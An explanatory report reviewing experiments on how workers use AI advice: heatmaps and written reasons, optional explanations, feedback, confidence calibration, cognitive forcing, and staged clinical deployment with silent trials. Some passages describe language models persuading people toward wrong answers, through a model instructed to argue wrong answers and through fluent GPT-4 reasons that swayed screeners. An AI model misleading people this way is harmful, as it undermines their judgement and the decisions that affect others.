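Wang and colleagues found that apparent contradictions in the algorithm's output led evaluators to disagree with it and helped them do so at the right moments. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant but list a long record of repaying loans on time among its factors. An evaluator can see that this is odd and look at the application again without understanding how the algorithm works. Ordinary differences between how evaluators and the algorithm judged applications also led to disagreement, but did not improve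 decisions, and too much disagreement made them worse.

Working with the algorithm also led evaluators to reject fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default. At MIT Solve, by contrast, written reasons had increased wrongful rejections.

Wang and colleagues varied whether people saw reasons, but not whether those reasons contained a contradiction. Contradictions may be more common in unusual applications, where the algorithm makes more mistakes anyway. They could still be a useful warning sign, but only if the explanation reveals them, and a language model asked to justify a refusal might leave out the applicant's good record. Attribution methods can also disagree about whether a factor counted for or against an applicant, so an apparent contradiction may come from the explanation method rather than the algorithm.

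The largest benefits come from two experiments with heatmaps. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one with workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and another with radiologists in the United States.

The 48 factory workers had almost 14 years' experience on average. Each had 35 minutes to inspect pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approve or reject each board. They saw each picture next to a picture of a faultless board, along with a quality score from an AI system. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 out of 100 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that marked where the defect might be.

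Senoner and colleagues measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards that a worker approved and the share of defective ones that she rejected. A worker can't do well on this measure by approving everything. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% for workers who saw only the score and 96.3% for those who also saw heatmaps. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 12 percentage points.

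The 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (interval about 1 to 8). By a standard conversion, the SMD was about 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, compared with Haag's average of 0.09 for adding explanations to AI advice.

The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The paper's percentages can therefore be converted into the average number of mistakes per person.

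| Mistake | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: overruled the AI when it was right (195 boards) | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Factory workers: followed the AI when it was wrong (5 boards) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Radiologists: overruled the AI when it was right (45 X-rays) | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Radiologists: followed the AI when it was wrong (5 X-rays) | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Most of the benefit came from fewer wrong overrides. Factory workers who saw only the AI's score made about 13 mistakes each, so they would have done better by copying the AI. Those who also saw heatmaps made about three, and 73.1% of them had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone. They also caught more of the AI's errors, but there were only five to catch, and the difference was about half a board per worker.

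Radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with online workers, but here the gain was much larger than the loss. Even with heatmaps, the radiologists made about ten mistakes each, compared with the AI's five. Most of the radiologists' mistakes were false alarms. The AI missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average, with or without heatmaps. A missed lesion is usually the more serious mistake, so these totals are a poor reason for a hospital to prefer the AI.

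Neither group took significantly longer with heatmaps. Factory workers spent about five seconds on each picture and radiologists about ten.

Heatmaps were probably more useful in the factory than in radiology because workers could check them at a glance. If a heatmap marked one corner of a circuit board, they could compare that corner with the picture of the faultless board and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks at a marked patch of lung still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. The factory check required little specialist knowledge. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with online workers, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory staff.

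The workers did not know how accurate the AI was. The heatmaps may have helped partly by showing them that it was usually right, which a manager could have told them without heatmaps. The pictures included more defects than the workers would normally see. A session of up to 35 minutes also can't show whether they would still check the heatmaps after a year. Senoner heads an AI company, EthonAI, so he may have a commercial interest in the results.

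Senoner and Feuerriegel, in *Augmented intelligence*, describe a different use of explanations at a semiconductor factory. Software showed engineers which production variables were associated with defects. The engineers then ran experiments to find out which of those variables were causes, so they could test an explanation before acting on it. Losses from poor quality fell by more than half, but Senoner and Feuerriegel describe no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the engineers would have reduced losses without the explanations.

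### Explanations people chose not to see

Most experiments show the explanation automatically, but employees at work often have to click to see it, and they may prefer not to. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied this choice in an online experiment involving real loans. The participants were members of the public, not loan officers, but their decisions could determine whether a private US lender approved loans of $10,000.

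Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports an experiment with 2,512 participants. Each considered two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI had classified as low risk and one whom it had classified as high risk. Some participants earned a bonus that depended on whether the loans were repaid, while others were paid the same either way. Many could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's assessment. In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan preregistered a plan for some of them to first read a hint that the AI might have used financial information, and for others to read a hint that it might have used demographic information.

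According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in the scores than the others, and less interested in the explanations. When they knew that an explanation might involve race and gender, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it.

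Chan concludes that the results are consistent with wilful ignorance. By not looking at the explanation, participants could follow the AI without knowing that it discriminated. Those who saw that it had penalised a borrower for being female or non-White were more likely to override its recommendation, which could cost them money. A less likely reason for not looking is that participants did not expect an explanation to help them earn the bonus. That would apply to any explanation, yet the gap between the two groups almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. The gap also faded when participants expected a purely financial explanation.

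Real loan officers might behave differently, because an employee who may have to justify her decision to an auditor has more reason to read the explanation, unless she wants to be able to claim ignorance. Overriding a biased recommendation is also not always the right decision. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when explanations highlighted gender instead of task-relevant information. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

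In a second experiment, Chan found that people also undervalue explanations when no moral question is involved. Participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to find out whether this gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent that time studying full-time for a professional certificate.

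This information should have made the explanation more valuable. If the label was based on the gap, participants now knew that the AI had misread the gap and could disregard the label. If the label was based on something else, it might still be right. Yet the average amount that people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only among participants whom Chan had guided through the reasoning, by 23.7%.

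In Balakrishnan and colleagues' forecasting experiments, people made better use of their own knowledge once they learned which inputs the algorithm had used. Chan's result suggests that people may not ask for such information when they need it, so employers who make explanations optional may have to teach staff when to open them.

### Explaining decisions to the workers they affect

In all these experiments, people used explanations to make decisions about something or someone else. Gig workers, such as delivery riders, are often the ones being decided about, because an app gives them jobs and may assess their work. In *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, Yang, Lu and Cooke examine how different kinds of explanation affect whether these workers accept an AI's decisions and how they get on with management.

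Loan evaluators and delivery riders need different things from an explanation. An evaluator can overrule the algorithm, but a rider whose app has stopped offering her the best shifts usually can't. An explanation might help her change what she does or challenge the decision. If the app lists three late deliveries, she can check them against her own records and point out that a restaurant caused one of the delays, which she couldn't do if the app gave only "service quality" as the reason.

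Acceptance is a poor measure of whether an explanation has worked. A platform could get riders to accept unfair decisions by giving them persuasive reasons, just as GPT-4's reasons persuaded screeners to reject good proposals. A better test would be whether riders accept correct decisions and successfully challenge wrong ones. Successful challenges also require someone at the company who can reverse a decision.

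### Why the results differ

Many of the differences arise because people could check some explanations against the case but not others. Factory workers could look at the marked part of the board, and loan evaluators could see whether the algorithm's reasons were consistent with its recommendation. Screeners at MIT Solve could not check a claim that a proposal was unoriginal in the same way, and written reasons swayed them most on these subjective judgements.

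People must also be able to check the part that might be wrong. Allocators at Tapestry needed to know whether next week's sales would be like those of the last three weeks, and they could not judge this from the software's formula. They could only verify that it had averaged the three weeks correctly, which was not in doubt.

Expertise helps when the case contains something an expert can recognise. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people without medical training deferred to an AI's advice about skin cancer even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. But the experts at MIT Solve were no more resistant to GPT-4's reasons than other screeners, perhaps because the proposals were untested and contained little that an expert could recognise.

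Checking also has to be quick. The factory workers could use a heatmap within the five seconds they spent on each board. Checking a paragraph of reasons against a long proposal takes much longer, and a busy screener may settle for a paragraph that sounds right. None of these experiments varied time pressure, so its effect can only be inferred. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading test in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the task oneself. People tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either. Vasconcelos, a researcher quoted in the article, says that people are more likely to think about an explanation if it is simpler than the task.

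Screeners at MIT Solve who looked more closely at a recommendation to reject on factual grounds, judging by their clicks, were more likely to override it, especially when they were given the reasons for it. They may have clicked more because they already had doubts, so this does not prove that slowing people down would make them more critical.

Even a quick and easy check doesn't help if people have a reason to avoid it. Of these experiments, only Chan's varied how people were paid, and its results suggest that rewarding a lender's staff only for repaid loans may discourage them from looking for discrimination. The Siemens workers received their normal wages and the radiologists a fixed fee, so neither group had a financial reason to ignore the heatmaps.

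Overconfidence can make people overrule an algorithm too often or too rarely. Allocators at Tapestry thought they understood sales well enough to correct the average, and overruled it too often. The researchers at MIT Solve think fluent reasons gave screeners a false sense of understanding, which made them overrule GPT-4 too rarely. An employer therefore can't judge explanations by how often staff override the AI. When the loan evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons, the number of overrides hardly changed, but more of them were right.

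## Feedback, confidence scores and prompts that help people judge the advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by a standardised mean difference of 0.64, but did worse than whichever of people or AI performed better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

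People and AI working together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when the people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, including two in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

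Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on newer, generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). An employer whose AI outperforms its staff could let the AI decide by itself, but laws or safety concerns often prevent this. The employer can instead add something to each recommendation that helps staff notice when it is likely to be wrong.

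### Telling people how their decisions turned out

A worker who never learns whether the advice was right has little basis for deciding how far to follow it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given participants feedback on outcomes during the main task. The table compares people using AI with either people or AI alone, whichever did better, so a negative number means the combination did worse.

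| Experimental conditions | Number of results | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. But both intervals for feedback include zero, and no experiment had randomly varied whether people received it. Some of the experiments with feedback were by Bansal and colleagues, who chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. This probably made it easier for people and AI together to beat either alone, and explanations did not improve overall accuracy in those experiments even with feedback. Berger and colleagues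 found that their results were in the same direction when they allowed for other differences between experiments one at a time, but they still call for direct tests.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had felt very sure about.

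Without feedback, the quality of the model's earlier advice made no clear difference to how many students it talked out of their right answer. The share was 38% after four pieces of good advice and 48% after four pieces of bad advice. When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, it was 67% after good advice and 21% after bad advice.

Feedback therefore protected students from a model that gave bad advice, but made them more likely to be misled when a generally reliable model made a mistake. They had learned how reliable the model was overall, which did not help them judge its advice on the last question. Few workplace systems are designed to mislead people, but a system with a good record can still be wrong about an unusual case. The students also had only five questions to learn from, much less time than workers have over weeks of use.

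Quick feedback is also hard to provide. Jones and colleagues point out that real outcomes may come late, depend on many other things or never become clear. A stock planner sees every week how many crates sold, but a recruiter never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done.

### Confidence scores

Before a worker decides a case, a confidence score shows her how likely the system is to be right about it. For this to work, the score must be calibrated, meaning it matches how often the system is right. If a system gives 100 cases a score of 80%, it should be right about roughly 80 of them. If it is right about only 65, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

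To summarise calibration in one figure, researchers sort cases into groups by their scores and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of all cases) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a system gives half of its cases a confidence score of 80% and gets 65% of them right, and gives the other half a score of 60% and gets 55% right. The error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

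Confidence scores need to be well calibrated, and they also need to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. A system that is right three-quarters of the time and scores every case at 75% has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't help a worker decide which recommendations to doubt.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested well-calibrated confidence scores with 72 online workers. Participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 from eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They made their own prediction and then chose whether to use the AI's instead. Some were shown how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

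Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore helped participants rely on the AI more when it was more reliable, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and both were less accurate on the same cases. Participants therefore had no better answer of their own when the AI's confidence was low, and usually agreed with it already when its confidence was high.

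When a worker and an AI disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so a low confidence score is a reason to overrule the AI only if the worker is right more often on cases of that kind. If the AI is right in 60% of those cases, a worker who is right in 55% should still follow it, but one who is right in 70% should keep her own answer.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed people SHAP explanations instead of confidence scores. The explanations did not make people rely on the AI more when its confidence was higher, but only nine people saw them.

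The 2025 paper *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a study in which people made more accurate final decisions when AI was presented as more confident than it was. This could happen if people otherwise rely too little on a good model. An employer that tried this would be misleading its staff and making weak advice harder for them to spot.

### Uncertainty in a language model's answers

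Chatbots seldom display a confidence score, so users have to infer the model's confidence from the text of its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely it was that answers from three language models were right. Participants saw the answers with explanations, but not the probability the model had calculated for each answer.

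On multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at spotting wrong ones. An opening such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording reflects its confidence by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's own probability. People then estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, but the answers they chose were no more accurate. Few participants knew enough about the questions to improve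 on the models, which were much weaker than today's. When participants rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on about 39% of those questions.

A model's statements about its own certainty can also be unreliable. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several measures of models' confidence across seven languages. Numerical scores stated in the models' answers were the worst calibrated, behind verbal expressions of confidence and internal probabilities. Calibration was best in English, so staff who use a chatbot in another language may get less reliable warnings of uncertainty.

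Training can reduce a model's overconfidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a small model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points before calibration training and by about 5 afterwards.

Designers still have to decide how to show uncertainty. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people differ a good deal in what they take "very confident" to mean. A percentage avoids that problem, but users may trust a precise number too much even if it is right on average, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026).

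Marking the uncertain parts of an answer can backfire too. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), uncertainty marks on small pieces of text made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marks on the relations within an answer led people to open fewer links and search the web less. These people seem to have relied on the AI to point out its weak points instead of checking for themselves.

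### Saying which inputs the system uses

Participants in the experiments by Zhang and by Steyvers usually knew little that the AI did not. Many workers do have extra information, but they need to know whether the system has already used it. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people increased their errors by 20–61% through their habit of always averaging their own forecasts with an algorithm's.

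Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 crates, and a stock planner knows that a local festival will add 40. If the algorithm hasn't allowed for the festival, the best forecast is 140. If it has, the best forecast is 100. A planner who averages the two will order 120, which is too few in the first case and too many in the second. She can't tell which mistake she is making unless she knows what information the algorithm uses.

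Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which inputs an algorithm used cut their errors by 25%, even when they could not see how it combined them. In another experiment, the researchers cut errors by 34% by encouraging people to stop averaging their own estimates with the algorithm's and to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from its figure.

Zhang and colleagues also told some participants that they could see marital status, which the model lacked. Telling them this made no clear difference, but leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave participants very little advantage. Listing a model's inputs is most useful when the missing information matters to the prediction.

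A list of the model's inputs is easy to provide and read, at least for a forecasting model with a few dozen inputs, but harder to write for a system that reads whole documents. The list can also give false reassurance. A nurse who sees kidney function on it may assume that the system has accounted for her patient's kidney disease, even if the model gives it almost no weight.

### Making advice cheap to check

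A worker who could spot a mistake may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Suppose that an AI system gets one insurance claim in ten wrong, and that each mistake takes a clerk 40 minutes to correct. Checking a claim saves her an average of 4 minutes of correction, so a 5-minute check loses her time. An explanation that shortens the check to 1 minute makes it worthwhile. If the system improves until it gets only one claim in fifty wrong, checking saves her an average of 0.8 minutes, which is less than even the 1-minute check takes. She might reasonably stop checking, although a mistake may harm the customer far more than it harms her.

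Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, but not on small and medium ones. On a large maze, following a highlighted line takes much less effort than searching the whole maze. In further experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. A highlighted line, for example, is easier to follow than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money.

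These results fit those from the Siemens factory, where heatmaps were also quick to check. But checking was unusually conclusive with the mazes, because a route through a wall is certainly wrong. A paragraph explaining why a loan is risky seldom contains such an obvious mistake. Shortening it would save the reader time but might not help her judge it.

### Making people decide first or wait

Another approach is to make people think about a case before they can follow the advice. Designers call features that do this cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three with 199 online workers. One made people choose an answer before they saw the AI's, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

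Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| Result | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with explanations and forcing |
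|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost by seeing wrong advice. It did not improve their results overall, because they also did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct with forcing and 72% without it, inferred from the figures). If the AI had been wrong only one time in ten and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered their overall accuracy. It therefore best suits work in which following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

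Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs. The apartment-price experiments gave some support for having people decide before they see the AI's advice, although people may then stick to their first answers.

The benefits may also differ between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped participants find the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed effort. But only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

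### Why users may dislike what helps them

Participants rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5) than without it (2.64). They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but both differences could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. They were more likely to follow its wrong advice about which ingredient to replace, but not clearly more likely to follow its correct advice.

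Buçinca and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in teaching, where students preferred easy, passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, but learned more from demanding ones. A firm that tests several versions of an AI system and keeps the one its staff like best could easily discard the one that protects them from the system's mistakes.

Users dislike some aids that improve their judgement, but not all. In their last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the task was harder. A highlighted route saves effort, so employers can expect less resistance to a list of inputs or an explanation that is quick to check than to a compulsory pause such as a 30-second wait, which adds effort.

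If only a pause or a first decision would catch serious mistakes, an employer could require one just in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. A hospital might require nurses to record their own judgement first when the system recommends moving a patient out of closer observation, but not when it recommends moving a patient into it. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study spent about 15 minutes on it in total, so the study can't show whether nurses would still think before answering after seeing the prompt hundreds of times.

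## How staged low-risk deployment works, and what experience does to trust

In a staged deployment, the employer introduces an AI system in steps, each with limited risk and a test the system must pass before the next. This should limit the harm from mistakes, because a small trial exposes few people to them. Whereas confidence scores and prompts help a worker judge one recommendation at a time, staged deployment should also let workers and their employer learn how good the system is by watching it work before much depends on it.

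In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers made a similar point about new products and practices in general. He listed trialability, or how far people can try something on a small scale, among five features that help an innovation spread. Iowa farmers, for example, planted hybrid maize on part of their land before planting all of it. Rogers thought trials mattered most to the earliest adopters, since later ones can learn from their neighbours. If so, the first ward to pilot a system will also influence what other wards think of it. But Rogers was explaining why innovations spread, and a bad one can spread too if its faults don't show up in a small trial.

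### From past data to routine use

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto took CHARTwatch through all the usual stages. The system warns staff when a patient on the general medicine ward is likely to die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers began with records of admissions since 2011. Some of the data were wrong, including a body temperature of 6,932 °C, so the developers capped extreme values. Clinicians said they could accept two false alerts for every correct one. The developers set the alert threshold so that about 40% of the patients it flagged in past data had deteriorated.

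The silent trial, in which the system ran on live cases but staff did not see its outputs, began in November 2019. During the trial, the hospital switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, so the developers had to rescale the test results. The developers also dropped data on medications and nurses' notes because the connections to those databases were unreliable. This did not make the model less accurate. The hospital had planned a four-month trial but added about six months when covid-19 changed the ward's patients, layout and teams.

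In August 2020, two of the ward's seven medical teams began to receive alerts, which they were to combine with their own judgement. The hospital added the nurses, the palliative care team and the other five medical teams over six weeks. A committee of doctors, nurses and technical staff met weekly, and later monthly, to monitor the system and refine what staff should do after an alert. When staff complained that a few patients triggered many alerts, the hospital stopped sending alerts about a patient after the fifth.

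Other organisations have described what to test at each stage. *Accelerating health system innovation*, an account of practice at Duke University's health system, describes measuring the number of alerts per shift and the consequences of each kind of error before a system is used on a ward. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 review of AI in women's reproductive health, covers the later stages. The table combines their advice with St. Michael's example to show how a hospital might organise the stages.

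| Stage | What to measure | Who decides to go on | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Accuracy, alerts per shift, cost of errors | Developers and senior clinicians | Missing targets agreed in advance |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on live cases, late or missing data | Developers, IT staff and clinicians | A large fall in accuracy, or inputs that arrive too late |
| Advice to a few teams | Whether staff understand it, and why they override it | A committee that includes users | Confusion, too many alerts or harmful advice |
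| Wider use | Results for patients, against similar wards without the system | Hospital management | No benefit, or new harm |
| Routine use | Accuracy over time, changes in patients or equipment | A standing committee that can suspend the system | Missing inputs, or accuracy outside set limits |

The choice of measure can decide whether a system passes. CHARTwatch's AUC, a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, was 0.79 in the silent trial and 0.76 in the first 19 months of live use. For predicting death or intensive care within the next 48 hours, its AUC was only 0.63 in the silent trial but 0.75 in live use. Even on a broader definition of deterioration, only 31% of the patients it flagged in the silent trial deteriorated, and 27% in live use. The live rate meant nearly three false alerts for each correct one, when clinicians had asked for two.

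The hospital went ahead anyway. That was perhaps reasonable, since the whole ward received only two or three alerts a day and a false one mainly leads to some extra checks. Still, a target is a real test only if people agree beforehand which figure counts and what happens if the system misses it. There is also little evidence that organisations enforce such limits later. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found few studies of how organisations monitor, change or retire their models.

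Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on the advice. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, the record looks the same as a false alarm. Pou-Prom and colleagues warn that retraining a model on such records could make it worse, because the model would learn that similar patients are safe. To measure the benefit to patients, a hospital needs a comparison group. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Verma and colleagues later studied 13,649 admissions to general medicine, before and after CHARTwatch was introduced, and 8,470 admissions to other medical wards that received no alerts. Changes on those other wards suggest what would have happened in general medicine without the system.

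### What a silent trial can find

A system can do well on past data and then fail on live cases. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past data. In a silent trial with 523 kidney scans from 150 children, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, because it predicted surgery for every kidney.

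The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC reached 0.91. The second trial was necessary because the team had found the fix by testing changes on the cases from the first. The repaired model still wrongly predicted surgery for 46% of the kidneys that did not need it.

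Smaller drops in performance seem to be common. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predicted laboratory results at Stanford, in which AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data. One likely reason is that old records contain information that would not have been available when the prediction was made. The paper therefore advises hospitals to base the final decision to launch on results from a silent trial.

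No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found on the spot, and the trials reported relatively little about how people would use the system. Melissa McCradden, a co-author, wants silent trials to become mandatory in medicine, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

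Silent trials could also record what staff decide without the system's help, which most field experiments don't do. A hospital can then count how often staff and the system were each right when they disagreed. As the example of the safety inspectors showed, that ratio largely determines whether following the system more often would improve decisions, so the hospital can estimate the benefit before anyone receives advice.

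But staff can't learn to trust or distrust outputs they never see. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a test at Singapore General Hospital of a chatbot that advises on preparing patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors first settled each decision as usual, consulting a senior doctor if necessary. Only then could they put the question to the chatbot, and they recorded whether its advice matched what they had agreed with the senior doctor. This lets staff see the chatbot's mistakes at little risk to patients, though advice that matches a senior doctor's view can still be wrong.

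### How little a short pilot proves

A pilot without a single error can sound like strong evidence. If a system gets a share *p* of cases wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets *n* cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

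| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that errs in 5% of cases will get through 60 cases without an error about 5% of the time. After 100 cases without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean about 300 mistakes in the next 10,000 cases. One error among the 100 raises that upper limit to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%.

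Small pilots take a long time to collect even this much evidence. At the average rate in live use, two teams at St. Michael's would together receive about five alerts a week and need nearly 12 weeks to reach 60. The hospital extended the system to everyone in half that time. Its pilot could still reveal workflow problems, which may show up after a few alerts, but evidence of accuracy had to come from the silent trial and later monitoring.

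How precisely a silent trial can measure a system's detection rate often depends on the number of bad outcomes, which can be much smaller than the number of cases. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent trial that collected 375 chest X-rays in about a month. Only 38 were from patients who deteriorated within four days. If a system caught 30 of those 38, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 64% to 89%. A model that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital is easier to test, because every stay provides a result. A London children's hospital collected data on 1,052 stays in six months for *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

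Deterioration was also less common in the covid-19 trial, where it followed about 10% of scans, compared with 20% in the past data. Suppose a system flags 80% of patients who will deteriorate and 20% of those who won't. Half of its alerts are correct when 20% of patients deteriorate, but only 31% are correct when 10% do, even though the system hasn't changed.

The rule of three assumes that later cases will resemble those in the pilot, but they may not if the employer keeps the pilot low-risk, because low-risk cases are often the easy ones. If a system gets 1% of routine insurance claims wrong and 15% of complicated ones, a pilot on routine claims will suggest an error rate of 1%, however many claims it covers. Once complicated claims make up 30% of the system's work, the rate will be 5.2%. One solution is to let the system advise on routine claims while it runs silently on complicated ones.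 Results from volunteers can be misleading for a similar reason, since volunteers may be better at using the system, or more patient with it, than colleagues who have to use it.

Individual workers see even less evidence than their employer. If ten nurses share 60 cases equally, each sees six. With an error rate of 5%, about three-quarters of the nurses will see no errors, while a nurse who sees one may conclude that the system is wrong a sixth of the time. People can lose confidence sharply after seeing an algorithm err, so the two groups may form opposite views of the same system. Showing everyone the combined results would give them a better basis for judging it.

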